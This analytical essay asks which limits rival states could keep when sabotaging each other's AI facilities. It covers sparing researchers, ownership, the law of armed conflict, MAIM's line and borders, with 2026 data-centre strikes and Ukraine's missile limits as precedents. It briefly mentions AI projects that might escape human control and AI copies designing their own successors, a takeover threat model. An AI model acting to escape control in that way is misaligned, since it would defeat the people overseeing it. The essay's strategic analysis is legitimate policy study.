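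MAIM, the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, is meant for such crises. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give an example of an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres and power plants. The ladder's targets include model files, code, chips and buildings, but no step involves killing researchers. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities, which would make it easier to hit the machines without killing anyone nearby.

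A rival reading this ladder couldn't tell whether Hendrycks and colleagues had ruled out killing researchers or just hadn't discussed it. They also expect that Chinese nationals would make up a large share of the staff on any American crash programme to build superintelligence. China would then have a reason to spare the staff even if it cared nothing for the limit, so its restraint would be weaker evidence to the United States that China accepted the limit.

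### Deaths that come later

People can also die because a data centre fails. A worse failure than Amazon's in March could cut off hospital records or the software that controls a power grid, and people might die days later in another city.

Patients killed by a data centre outage are harder to count than engineers killed by a missile, whose deaths would be known the same day. Suppose the hospitals that rely on one data centre normally record 1,000 deaths a month. Chance alone would usually move the total between about 940 and 1,060, so if an outage killed 30 patients, that month's figure would probably look normal. The total also varies with the season and with epidemics, which would make the 30 deaths even harder to detect.

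Even a single death can be hard to attribute to a cyberattack. In 2020 criminals disabled the computers of a hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance had to take a seriously ill woman to another city, where she died. German prosecutors investigated whether the attack had killed her and concluded that they could not prove that it had, because she might have died anyway.

An attacker could thus believe it had spared people while its victim believed the opposite, and neither could prove it was right. Perhaps more often, the victim would be too unsure to retaliate, and the limit would hold even as people died. A limit based on visible deaths is easy to keep partly because it does not count less visible ones, so it may permit attacks that kill more people than a missile would.

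Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections that would let rivals tell a dangerous AI project from a data centre that only runs consumer services. Such inspections could reduce indirect deaths if the dangerous project had its own site.

### Warnings to leave

An attacker that wants to show it is sparing people can warn them. On 31 March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards told employees of 18 technology companies to leave "to preserve their lives", according to Channels TV's *Iran Vows To Target US Tech Firms If More Leaders Are Killed* (2026). Infobae reported that in the same statement the Guards called the institutions involved "legitimate targets". Kurdistan24's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards Threaten US Tech Firms Amid Escalating Tensions* adds that the Guards told the companies to expect "the destruction of their relevant units" in return for any further assassination from 8 p.m. the next day.

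Iran's warning could have been restraint, since its enemies were killing its leaders and it threatened to respond by destroying property after the staff had left. It could equally have been intimidation, and Iran could blame anyone who stayed for their own death. Iran may have had both motives. An attacker could issue the same warning whether it hoped to spare people or to frighten them, so the warning alone is little evidence of Iran's motive.

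The March warning told the employees themselves to leave. In July, by contrast, the Guards told civilians to keep away from buildings that American soldiers were using as secret quarters, according to Express News' *iran urges regions citizens to stay 500 meters from us troops* (2026). That warning could protect neighbours but not the soldiers, who were the target.

A warning is also more convincing when it names one building and a time, and the attack hits that building after people have left. The March statement gave a time but covered 18 companies' premises in every country of the region, with no date when staff could safely return. Staff cannot stay away indefinitely, and they go back if nothing happens. Iran's warning to Iraq in January 2020 was better evidence of restraint, because missiles followed it promptly and Iran had given up some surprise.

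The law of armed conflict requires attackers to warn civilians when circumstances permit, so a government may issue a warning on its lawyers' advice, without intending to signal anything to its enemy. Civilians who ignore a warning do not lose their protection.

### Engineers, stored models and skills

"Sparing people" can mean not aiming at them, not hitting occupied buildings, or not killing anyone. If a missile destroys a server hall at night and kills two technicians, the attacker can say that it aimed at the servers, but the victim can point to the two deaths. Lin-Greenberg's survey suggests that some victims would object even if the technicians had got out alive.

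Attackers have a reason to prefer a rule against aiming at people, because only they know what they were aiming at. That also makes it a poor limit, since the other side can't check it. The other side can check a rule that nobody dies, but no attacker can guarantee that outcome, so the accidental death of one technician could end the limit. The two governments would need some way to admit an accident and be believed, as the Allied commander apparently was after the gas release at Anzio.

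A stored AI model is neither equipment nor a person. Under an "equipment only" rule, the two sides could argue about whether deleting a model is allowed. A "kill nobody" rule plainly allows deletion, even though losing a model with no surviving copy might hurt its owner more than losing a building. Hendrycks and colleagues place stealing models and deleting code below physical strikes on their escalation ladder. A rule against killing is simpler because it doesn't distinguish between these acts.

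Skills are a more serious problem for this limit, because engineers who lose their machines still know how to build new ones. Attacks on equipment mostly cause delay, so an attacker that wants more than that has a reason to target the people. Killings of nuclear scientists, such as Israel's in Iran in June 2025, are the violations that observers notice most.

That temptation makes sparing researchers a meaningful signal, but it also means the limit will be hardest to keep when attacks on machines have failed. However, the United States and China both depend on large numbers of AI researchers, so they would gain more equally from this limit than from a promise to spare data centres.

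### When an army may attack a civilian worker

Under the law of armed conflict, civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) sets out how the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) interprets this rule. Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* summarises the ICRC's three conditions for direct participation, all of which an act must meet. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or to kill people or damage objects that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, in one step, for example as an integral part of a particular operation. It must also be meant to help one side against the other.

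A researcher who trains a general-purpose model at a company would not meet the second condition, because other people make many decisions between that work and any harm on a battlefield. An engineer who runs a targeting system for a headquarters during an operation could meet all three. Many jobs fall in between. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* asks whether writing code counts regardless of how an army later uses the code, and whether the engineer stays a target for as long as the army uses it.

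Governments don't have to accept the ICRC's reading, which the ICRC describes as solely its own view. Krebsbach's *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017) contrasts it with the American military's manual, under which commanders weigh the circumstances of each case. The disagreement is sharpest over weapons scientists, the nearest precedent for AI researchers. According to a Völkerrechtsblog post, the ICRC's guidance treats scientists as taking only an indirect part in hostilities, while a 1989 American memorandum called civilian scientists in key weapons posts "quasi-combatants" and potential targets. The law journal JUSTICE lists scientists working for Iran's defence ministry among people who take a direct part.

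On any of these views, an enemy's belief that a company is guilty does not decide whether its employees may be attacked. An article in Just Security about attacks on political leaders described the test as "function or conduct, not blame-worthiness". By that test, the Guards' claim that technology companies helped to design assassinations could not make all of those companies' employees targets, and Iran would have to show what each person did.

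Members of the armed forces are lawful targets at any time, whatever their duties, and the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* explains that this includes scientists. A government that put its AI researchers in uniform would remove their legal protection in wartime.

Civilian status doesn't guarantee the safety of engineers inside a data centre. If the data centre is a lawful target, the attacker must weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage, but may lawfully go ahead if the deaths would not be excessive.

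Two governments could each follow their own lawyers' advice about which AI staff may be killed and still accuse each other of murder. A promise not to kill civilian AI staff, whatever they work on, would leave less to dispute. But it would also protect an engineer who runs a targeting system, and a government might soon break the promise if that engineer's work were killing its soldiers.

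## Government sites and commercial sites

Any rule about killing engineers has to deal with civilians who do an army's work. A rule about buildings could avoid this problem by distinguishing them by owner. A state would attack AI facilities that its enemy's government owns and spare those that companies own. Ownership is a difference of kind rather than degree, and it is usually public knowledge. But both sides would have to classify each building the same way, and the attacker would have to accept hitting only the government's facilities.

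### Who owns the computing power

Governments and universities' share of the world's known AI supercomputing performance fell from about 60 per cent in 2019 to about 15 per cent in 2025, while companies' share rose from less than 40 per cent to about 80, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025). The remaining machines had both public and private owners, or belonged to private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government. The largest known public machine, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California, had 22 per cent of the performance of the largest known company machine, xAI's Colossus.

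The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers, so adding one large machine could change the shares. But governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the companies' true share may be even higher.

A newer estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation, is that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the computing power in the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Owners of the other 29 per cent include smaller cloud companies, AI developers such as xAI, Chinese firms and government laboratories. Epoch AI has no separate figure for governments, but their share must be far less than 29 per cent. Even the government-backed projects outside the United States that the chipmaker Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" seem to belong mostly to companies.

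An attacker that spared every company site could still hit laboratory supercomputers such as El Capitan, university machines and military data centres. These are poor targets for a state that wants to slow its rival's AI, because companies carry out the vast majority of AI training runs. Suppose the rival lost every government and university machine, and with them 15 per cent of its computing power. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the rival's stock kept growing at that rate, it would recover the loss in about eight weeks, or about eleven if it had lost 20 per cent.

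An attacker with that aim would give up nearly everything it wanted by keeping to the limit, so its restraint would be convincing but probably wouldn't last. An attacker that only wanted to disrupt the enemy's army would give up much less, but its restraint would be harder for the enemy to recognise. Suppose a restrained attacker aims only at government sites and hits company sites by mistake in 2 per cent of its strikes. If an unrestrained attacker ignored ownership and hit government sites in only 15 per cent of its strikes, three strikes on government sites in a row would raise an observer's belief in the limit from 50 per cent to over 99. But an unrestrained attacker at war would probably strike military sites first anyway. If 70 per cent of its strikes hit government sites, the same three strikes would raise the observer's belief only to 73 per cent.

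The rule also suits some states better than others. Pilz and colleagues found about 75 per cent of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. If companies own a similar share of that performance in each country, a rule that spared commercial sites would protect about five times as much computing power in the United States as in China.

### The two-part test

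Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for attacking a building or other object, whoever owns it. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either condition is a civilian object, and no army may attack it. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the protocol, but Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that governments generally accept this definition as binding on every state.

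For a data centre, the important words are "use", meaning what it is doing now, and "purpose", meaning what the enemy intends to do with it. The first condition is fairly easy to meet. A centre that processes military intelligence or runs an army's AI systems makes an effective contribution, while one that only stores personnel files on park rangers does not. A contract between the owner and a defence ministry is not enough, because the building itself has to serve the army. It is also not enough that someone could convert the building to military use. According to Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, the attacker needs evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use it for military ends.

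The advantage has to be military, so frightening investors or pushing the enemy towards negotiations doesn't qualify. The American government interprets the first condition broadly, to include objects that sustain the enemy's ability to fight, such as oil exports that pay for the war. Most states and commentators reject this, because almost any productive business would then be a target. A government that applied the American reading to AI could argue that a cloud company's profits help to fund the war.

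Lawyers apply the test to one object at a time, and the answer can change. In July 2026 Ukrainian drones hit two warehouses belonging to Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, killing eight employees. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the warehouses supplied components for drones. If he was right and destroying them hindered the Russian army, they were lawful targets, but that would not make Wildberries' other warehouses lawful targets. If they only stocked electronics that an army might one day buy, they were civilian objects. An outsider who saw the burning buildings could not tell whether they had been lawful targets.

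An object that meets both conditions is a military objective, but the attacker still has to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The proportionality rule also forbids excessive civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property, including indirect harm that the attacker can foresee, such as deaths in a hospital that loses a critical service. Mere inconvenience, such as a day without online banking, doesn't count. Lawyers haven't settled whether the loss of a service ever counts when nobody suffers physical harm. Attackers also seldom know which services run in a particular data centre, so they may be unable to foresee much of the harm.

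### When soldiers and civilians share a building

Many data centres serve armies and civilians at once. Most lawyers treat a building as a single object, so one room of military servers can make the whole building a target. A minority holds that if the attacker can identify and hit only the part in military use, the rest remains civilian.

Lawyers disagree more sharply about what goes into the proportionality calculation. The United States and Israel hold that when an attacker can't hit one part of a building without damaging the rest, the damage to the civilian parts doesn't count, while the ICRC holds that it does. All three agree that harm to civilians inside counts. If a missile destroyed a server hall in which one rack in twenty belonged to an army, an American lawyer would weigh any civilian deaths and any damage to neighbouring buildings, and an ICRC lawyer would also weigh the loss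 of the civilian racks.

Legal writers reached different conclusions about the March strikes on Amazon, partly because outsiders did not know what the sites' computers were doing. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, called the strikes likely war crimes, because no public information supported Iran's claim that the sites served its enemies' armed forces. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher quoted by Euronews (2026), thought it "very likely" that the infrastructure was purely civilian. Just Security's March article found too little information to judge. It said the United States probably did not keep sensitive data there, since American rules require cloud contractors to store defence data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an official approves an exception. It said armies were more likely to have used the sites to run AI systems, which work faster when the computers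 are nearby.

The writers differ more fundamentally over whether an attack would have been lawful if American forces had been using the sites. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) says there would be a serious case for treating a centre that materially supported military intelligence or targeting as a military objective. Moffet and Travers think that an attack on it might still be indiscriminate, because a missile can't single out the military servers. They cite the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of international law on cyber operations, which condemns a cyberattack on a whole data centre when the attacker could have aimed at the military servers alone. The comparison is imperfect, because an attacker with only missiles may have no narrower option. If the building as a whole is a lawful target, as most lawyers hold, the harm to its civilian users is a question of proportionality.

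Sources also disagree, though less than it seems, about how backups affect the lawfulness of attacking a data centre. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR, says that an attacker should assess the military advantage without regard to spare capacity elsewhere. Just Security agrees that backups don't stop a data centre from being a military objective, but says they reduce the advantage that the attacker may weigh against civilian harm. On that view, a well-designed commercial cloud is harder to attack lawfully than a single military server room with no backup.

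SMEX, a digital-rights group, argues that data centres should not be lawful targets at all. It also urges governments and operators to take precautions to keep data centres from becoming lawful targets, and so concedes that they could.

The legal rule and the ownership rule can therefore conflict over the same building. The law may permit an attack on a company's data centre because of its use, and forbid one on a government data centre that holds only tax records. If two governments both wanted a limit but followed different rules, each would see the other as breaking it. In the bargaining experiments, players coordinated less well when two competing principles drew their attention, even when both were fair.

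A limit on targets needs the threat of retaliation behind it, but the law also restricts the obvious retaliation for an attack on a company's data centre, which is to hit one in return. Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects. China has joined the protocol, while the United States has not and disputes that the ban binds every state. Even a state outside the protocol must first demand that the enemy stop, try other means and give a warning, and it may retaliate only against the state that broke the law. According to Just Security, the tit-for-tat attacks between Iran and its enemies in 2026 did not meet these conditions.

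### Armies as cloud customers

Modern armies collect more data from satellites and drones than their own servers can process, so they rent computing power from companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share an American defence contract called the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel's armed forces and its financial sector under a single deal, and NATO has bought a secure cloud from Google. An enemy can learn from the news that these contracts exist, but not which buildings are used to carry them out.

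Unit 8200, an Israeli army intelligence unit, reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft cut off the unit's access in the autumn of 2025. If the reports are right, a Dutch commercial data centre held military intelligence and then stopped, which would not have required any change to the building.

Iran's data centres are mixed too. American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. One of them reportedly had links to the Revolutionary Guards, according to SMEX. If the attackers were choosing only military sites, Iran had little chance of noticing, because at least one of the sites had no reported military link and the disputed strike on Bank Sepah followed a few days later.

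China's government encourages commercial firms to share technology with the army, under a policy called military–civil fusion. The Pentagon keeps a list of companies that it says work with the Chinese military, and in January 2025 it added Tencent, which runs one of China's largest cloud services. Tencent called this a mistake. Even if the Pentagon was right about the company, the law would still require an attacker to know what a particular building does.

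State ownership makes the ownership rule harder to apply in China than in the United States. China Telecom and China Mobile sell cloud services to ordinary businesses, but the Chinese state controls both companies. An American planner could reasonably class their data centres as government sites, while a Chinese planner could as reasonably class them as commercial. The two sides would probably discover this disagreement only through a strike.

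Governments could solve part of this problem by keeping military work in separate buildings. Just Security describes Amazon's modular data centres for the Pentagon, self-contained units that the armed forces can set up away from civilian servers. South Korea built a separate data centre for its defence documents, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. But separation isn't always practical. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers who advise technology companies, explains that cloud providers often keep military and civilian data on the same machines, separated only by software. When an army buys an ordinary commercial service, the provider may be unable to separate the two at all.

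The law requires governments to protect their own civilians from the effects of attacks where feasible. Moffet and Travers read this as a duty to put military computing in separate buildings, just as a state may not put a munitions factory in a residential area. UNIDIR leaves open whether the law requires this separation. Just Security lists separation as one possible precaution, and suggests that a government that can't do this could at least keep military work out of data centres that support hospitals or banks.

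If an enemy spared commercial sites, a government would have a reason to move more military work into them for safety, and the enemy would then have a reason to stop sparing them. Keeping military computing in separate buildings would solve this problem, but it would also reveal which buildings to attack, so each government would prefer the other to separate its computing first.

### Threatening projects and consumer services

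Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, would divide AI facilities by what they do. They want states to deter "destabilizing" AI projects, those that might give one state dominance over the others or escape human control, while leaving alone the data centres that run ordinary consumer services. This line protects most of what civilians use. Unlike the ownership rule, it also lets an attacker hit the sites it fears most, so a frightened government has less reason to break it.

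But an outsider would struggle to see it. The companies that train the most capable models also rent out computing power and run consumer products, often from the same fleet of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. About half of Google's machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, and the company divides the rest between its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and uses such as recommendation systems. Some recommendation systems now use the same kind of neural network as chatbots.

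The uses of data centres also change faster than the buildings. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing roughly evenly between research and serving its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The year before, research had taken the larger share. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had been using for its own models, and satellite photographs of the building would not show that change.

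A site that mostly serves consumers could also hide a large project. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company supercomputers consistently had about ten times the performance the largest training runs needed. An owner could therefore have given nine-tenths of such a machine to customers and still trained a leading model on the rest. Their calculation leaves out the experiments that come before a final training run, so a real project would need more than a tenth of the machine, but not all of it.

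The project that most worries Hendrycks and colleagues would be even harder to identify. They describe 10,000 copies of an AI that do AI research at perhaps 100 times human speed and design their own successors. From outside, chips running these copies look much like chips running an AI that answers customers' questions.

The exception is a crash programme run by a government. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily observe an American project that gathered chips and researchers in a desert compound. The project easiest to recognise as threatening would thus be a government site, and the two rules would have the same result in its case. But neither country needs to build such a site, and the threat of attack is a good reason not to.

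MAIM's supporters can reply that spies will learn what satellites can't see, but while spying may tell the attacker what it is hitting, it doesn't make the line common knowledge. If an intelligence service learns that a dangerous model is being trained in one building of a cloud region, and its government destroys that building, the owner's country sees an attack on a commercial data centre. The attacker could explain itself only by publishing its evidence, which might expose its source, and the victim might not believe the evidence. Inspections that both sides agreed to beforehand would avoid this.

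Whether a project is threatening is also partly a matter of degree. A model that helps customers write software can also help its developer build the next model, and there is no obvious point at which this help becomes the automated research that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

MAIM's line also fits the law badly. A company that trains a very capable model for commercial reasons may frighten a rival more than any army base, but its data centre remains a civilian object unless there is reliable evidence that an army will use it. A government following MAIM could commit what its enemy and most international lawyers would call a war crime by attacking the one target it had a strategic reason to attack.

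### Four invented sites

The table shows how each rule would treat four invented sites in the same country.

| Site | Rule by owner | Law of armed conflict | MAIM's line | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military-only centre on an air base | Attack | Lawful target if hitting it brings a definite advantage | Spare, unless it runs a threatening project | Location, owner and guards |
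| Consumer service that runs a chatbot and video recommendations | Spare | Civilian object | Spare | Owner, but not what the chips are doing |
| Cloud region with some defence customers | Spare | Depends on the building and the day | Spare, unless a threatening project rents space there | Owner, and perhaps the contract |
| Company campus that trains frontier models | Spare | Civilian object without evidence of military use | Attack | Size, owner and power supply |

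A data centre used only by the military is the easiest to judge. It is a recognisable type of target, nobody doubts who uses it, and both sides have centres like it. If an attacker hits it and spares the town beside it, the enemy can understand the choice. But attacking a military site such as an air base is normal in war, so the strike gives the enemy almost no evidence about whether the attacker would spare a company's data centre.

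All three rules spare the consumer service, so the two governments needn't agree on why they are sparing it. A stray hit would also do less damage to the limit here than elsewhere, because none of the rules gives the attacker a reason to hit the service on purpose. But an attacker that wants a military advantage gains little by hitting a video service, so the victim learns little when it doesn't. Restraint is better evidence of a limit when the attacker wants to hurt the economy, as Iran's security chief said he did, because that attacker is giving up something it wants.

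Suppose the cloud region has twelve buildings, and that defence customers account for a twentieth of the work and use two of the buildings. An attacker that knows about the contract but not which buildings it uses, and so picks one at random, has a five in six chance of destroying a purely civilian one. Even if its spies identify the right two, the operator can move the defence work to the other ten by changing some software, so the attacker's information may be out of date. After a strike, the attacker will say that it hit a military target and the victim will say that it bombed a bank's servers, and both could be true.

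An enemy therefore cannot tell by observation whether a cloud region is a military target, and a single strike on one could end the limit. An attacker that regards cloud regions as military will hit them on purpose, and the victim will count each strike as a violation. If two states want to keep any limit on attacking data centres, they need to agree in advance whether it protects cloud regions. A rule that spares everything a company owns is much easier to check than one that spares whatever no army is using, although it lets an army protect its computing by running it in a commercial cloud.

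The rules differ most in how they treat AI training campuses. These are huge, conspicuous and expensive, and the Modern War Institute at West Point expects them to become high-value targets. Sparing them would be the most convincing restraint that a rival worried about AI could show, but also the one it would be least likely to keep up.

Suppose the company finishes a model at the campus, copies it to the cloud region and then licenses it to the army, which uses it to choose targets. Just Security's March article explains that having trained a model there before the war doesn't make a data centre a military objective. The campus would still be a civilian object while it worked on the next commercial model, but the building in the cloud region that ran the army's copy would be a lawful target. An attacker that followed the law would bomb the cloud region, where the bank's servers are, and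 leave the campus alone, while one that followed MAIM would bomb the campus and leave the cloud region alone.

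## Home territory and third countries

The four invented sites were all in one country. Real companies often build abroad, so two states could also sort targets by country. They can usually agree on which country a building is in, even if they disagree about what it does.

### Why a border is easy to recognise

Schelling wrote in the 1960s that limited war had usually meant a war that left the two main adversaries' homelands untouched. In the extracts on Isegoria, he gives examples of restraint by both sides in Korea. American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu. The other side did not attack American bases in Japan, and fired at American ships only from shore guns.

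A border does well on most of the five questions about any proposed limit. A missile lands either inside or outside it, both sides have the same maps, and outsiders can usually find the crater within hours. Sparing the enemy's home territory would also mean giving up important targets, because most of the world's known AI computing power is in the United States and China.

There is also no obvious halfway point between sparing an enemy's homeland and attacking all of it. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, disputed this in 1962, when he proposed that even a major nuclear war on the two homelands could spare cities. A similar rule for AI conflicts might let each state attack remote data centres on the other's soil and nothing else. But that rule would be as hard for the other side to guess as any rule allowing "some nuclear weapons".

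Like the rule based on ownership, a rule sparing home territory would protect the projects that rivals fear most, so a state that feared being dominated would have a strong reason to break it.

The rule also needs a border that both sides accept. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, so if it bombed a chip plant there, it could say that it had not attacked another country. If China took the island and the United States then bombed the same plant, China could call that an attack on its homeland.

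### Several countries behind one building

A single AI facility can involve companies and users in several countries. The Emirati company G42 is building the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi for the American company OpenAI. Nvidia, also American, designs the campus's chips, and TSMC makes most such chips in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML. People in many countries will use the models that run on these chips. An attack on the campus would cross only the Emirati border, but most of the loss might fall outside the Emirates.

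A great deal of this investment has gone to the Gulf. According to Asia Society's *Iran Is Hitting Data Centers*, Microsoft has committed $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, and Amazon has pledged more than $5.3 billion for Saudi Arabia. OpenAI said its Abu Dhabi project was developed in close coordination with the American government, which makes it harder for an enemy to regard the campus as purely Emirati.

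| Facility | Host | Other countries with a stake | Promise to defend the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate campus | United Arab Emirates | United States, for the owners and chips | American forces have bases there, but no NATO-style treaty |
| Most plants making the most advanced chips | Taiwan | United States, for the designs; Netherlands, for the machines | No treaty; Washington leaves open whether it would fight |
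| ASML's lithography factory | Netherlands | Germany, for the mirrors; United States, for the light sources | NATO |
| Data centres in Johor | Malaysia | American and Chinese operators and customers | Four Commonwealth states have promised to consult |

Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon, and ASML is the only company that sells the kind needed for the most advanced chips. Destroying its factory would do little immediate damage to AI, because the machines already in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would keep running until their spare parts ran out. Destroying Taiwan's chip plants would stop most of the supply of new chips, though TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona.

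Some governments choose to store data outside their own territory. Scroll.in's *Are data embassies the future in era of conflicts* describes centres in one country that hold another country's data under the data owner's law. Estonia and Monaco both have one in Luxembourg. A missile that hit Estonia's would land in Luxembourg but destroy Estonian state records. Under a rule based on location, this would count as an attack on Luxembourg, though Estonians would probably see it as an attack on Estonia.

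### Moving the war onto someone else

A limit that spares the main adversaries' homelands can make a war between them smaller but still be bad for the countries where they fight. The Korean War left American and Soviet cities untouched but destroyed much of Korea.

Suppose a state plans 20 strikes on its rival's AI facilities, 15 on the rival's home territory and five in third countries. It then agrees to spare the rival's home territory, but redirects a third of those 15 strikes to third countries. The total falls from 20 to 10, while the number in third countries doubles from five to 10. The two adversaries can reasonably call this a success, but the host states, which had no part in the agreement, may be worse off.

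Cloud computing makes this more likely, because an army can use servers far from the fighting. UNIDIR warns that an attacker may feel compelled to strike neutral countries to cut off its enemy's computing. In *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect the spread of data centres to change defence planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific.

Governments threatened host states before data centres existed. When American U-2 spy planes flew over the Soviet Union in 1960, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev hinted that his rockets might hit the bases they used in Pakistan and Norway. Schelling doubted that the reason was military. He used the episode to show that governments like a response to fit the offence, and a base that launched the offending aircraft fits better than an unrelated target in the United States. Similarly, a foreign data centre that serves an enemy's army is an obvious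 target when retaliating against that army.

### Restraint, or lack of reach

Iran has struck the UAE and Bahrain but not the American mainland. Its missiles can't reach the mainland, so the lack of missile strikes there isn't evidence of restraint. According to Lawfare, American agencies warned repeatedly before and after the March strikes that hackers working for Iran were targeting critical infrastructure. If those warnings were right, Iran was willing to attack the homeland with the means it had. Its choice of Gulf sites is also consistent with limited range, since the American armed forces probably keep their most sensitive data elsewhere.

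In a war between the United States and China, China would have better evidence of whether the other side was showing restraint. American bombers and submarines can hit the Chinese mainland with conventional weapons, while China has far fewer conventional weapons that can reach the American mainland. If both mainlands were untouched after a month of fighting, Chinese officers would have good reason to think the United States was holding back. American officers would be less sure about China, and would learn more from what happened to bases within China's reach, such as those in Japan and Guam. But Guam is American territory, so the two sides would first need the same understanding of whether it counted as part of the homeland.

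How far a state can strike also changes during a war. A state that seems to respect a border may strike across it once it has a missile with enough range, and its enemy will think it has broken a promise that it never made. In Ukraine, the supplier of the missiles could decide when such strikes began.

### Western missiles and the Russian border

The United States and its allies gave Ukraine weapons from 2022 but limited where it could fire them. President Biden wrote on 31 May 2022 that his government was not "encouraging or enabling Ukraine to strike beyond its borders". The limit applied only to Ukraine, while Russia was already hitting targets all over the country. The US government kept to it because it feared a direct war with Russia.

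The next table draws mainly on The Moscow Times' *Timeline* and Allison's *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine* (2025). HIMARS is an American rocket launcher, ATACMS an American ballistic missile with a range of up to 300 km, and Storm Shadow a British cruise missile with a range of up to 250 km.

| Date | What the allies supplied or allowed | What Russia said or did |
|---|---|---|
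| June 2022 | HIMARS rockets with a 77 km range, for use inside Ukraine | Warned in September that longer-range missiles would make the United States a "party to the conflict" |
| May 2023 | Storm Shadow, for use in occupied Ukraine, including Crimea | Its ambassador in London called this a "big escalation" |
| October 2023 | ATACMS with a shortened range, for use in occupied Ukraine | Putin called it "another mistake" |
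| 30 May 2024 | HIMARS against Russian forces just across the border from Kharkiv | Warned of "fatal consequences" |
| August 2024 | Accepted Ukraine's use of Western weapons in its invasion of Russia's Kursk region | Announced an "anti-terrorist" operation |
| 17 November 2024 | ATACMS, then Storm Shadow, against targets deeper in Russia | Revised its nuclear doctrine and fired a new type of missile at Dnipro |

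An American official told The War Zone that the permission of May 2024 let Ukraine hit only Russian forces that were attacking the Kharkiv region or preparing to. The official said the ban on ATACMS and other long-range strikes inside Russia had not changed.

On 12 September 2024 Putin gave his most explicit warning, saying that NATO countries would be "at war with Russia" if they allowed long-range strikes. Later that month he proposed a nuclear doctrine that would treat an attack by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear state as a joint attack by both. Idarand (2025), in *For as Long as It Works*, argues that Russia timed the final version, released on 19 November, to coincide with the news about ATACMS.

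Biden changed his policy after North Korea sent about 11,000 troops to help Russia. Liang (2024) describes what followed in *Ukraine, Russia Exchange Missile Fire After U.S. Shift*. On 19 November Ukraine hit an arms depot in Russia's Bryansk region, reportedly with ATACMS. Two days later Russia fired the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at Dnipro. The missile carried no nuclear warheads. Russia had warned the United States beforehand, and it did not attack any NATO country. By May 2025 Ukraine's allies had dropped the remaining limits on range.

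### Was the border ever a threshold?

Russia may never have regarded the use of Western weapons across its border as a new stage of the war. The Cipher Brief's *Are Putin’s Red Lines Real Threats or Hollow Bluffs* notes that Ukraine eventually received every weapon Russia had warned about, and that Russia did not retaliate. Ukraine had been hitting Russia with its own drones for months, in one case 1,300 km from the front, and drones had struck the Bryansk depot in October. Matthew Savill of RUSI thought Russia had already "priced in" such missile strikes, because Ukraine had been using the same weapons in Crimea and the Donbas. Russia had annexed those regions, and after absorbing attacks on territory it called Russian, it could not easily treat the recognised border as inviolable.

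The other reading is that the border did matter, but the allies wore it down too slowly to provoke a reaction. Schelling described how a state can cross a boundary gradually, without one dramatic challenge to the enemy, a tactic now known as salami-slicing. Allison quotes a Russian analyst who said the Americans had cut Russia's red lines into "dozens of small thin red threads". American officials similarly described taking a step, seeing no escalation, and considering the next. According to *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (Stein, 2023), when there are few rules and great uncertainty, governments move in small steps and then wait.

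The lack of a severe reaction is only weak evidence that the border was never a threshold. If it never was, all six steps in the table were safe. If it was, suppose each small step carried a 10 per cent chance of a severe reaction. The allies would still have had a 53 per cent chance of completing all six without provoking one (0.9⁶). An observer who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the border was never a threshold at about 65 per cent. With a 30 per cent risk at each step, the figure would be 89 per cent. But those who believe in salami-slicing think it works by keeping the risk of each step low.

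Russia's responses suggest that the recognised border mattered somewhat to Moscow, though far less than Putin had claimed. When Ukraine fired ATACMS at Crimea, Russia mostly complained, but when Ukraine fired them across the recognised border, Russia used a missile that it had never used in war. Putin's warnings were not empty. The Nation (2024) reported that Russia had debated arming the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking ships in the Red Sea, and that American officials saw this as retaliation for the Kharkiv permission. Idarand thinks the warnings also delayed Western weapons and restricted their use, even though nearly all of the weapons eventually arrived.

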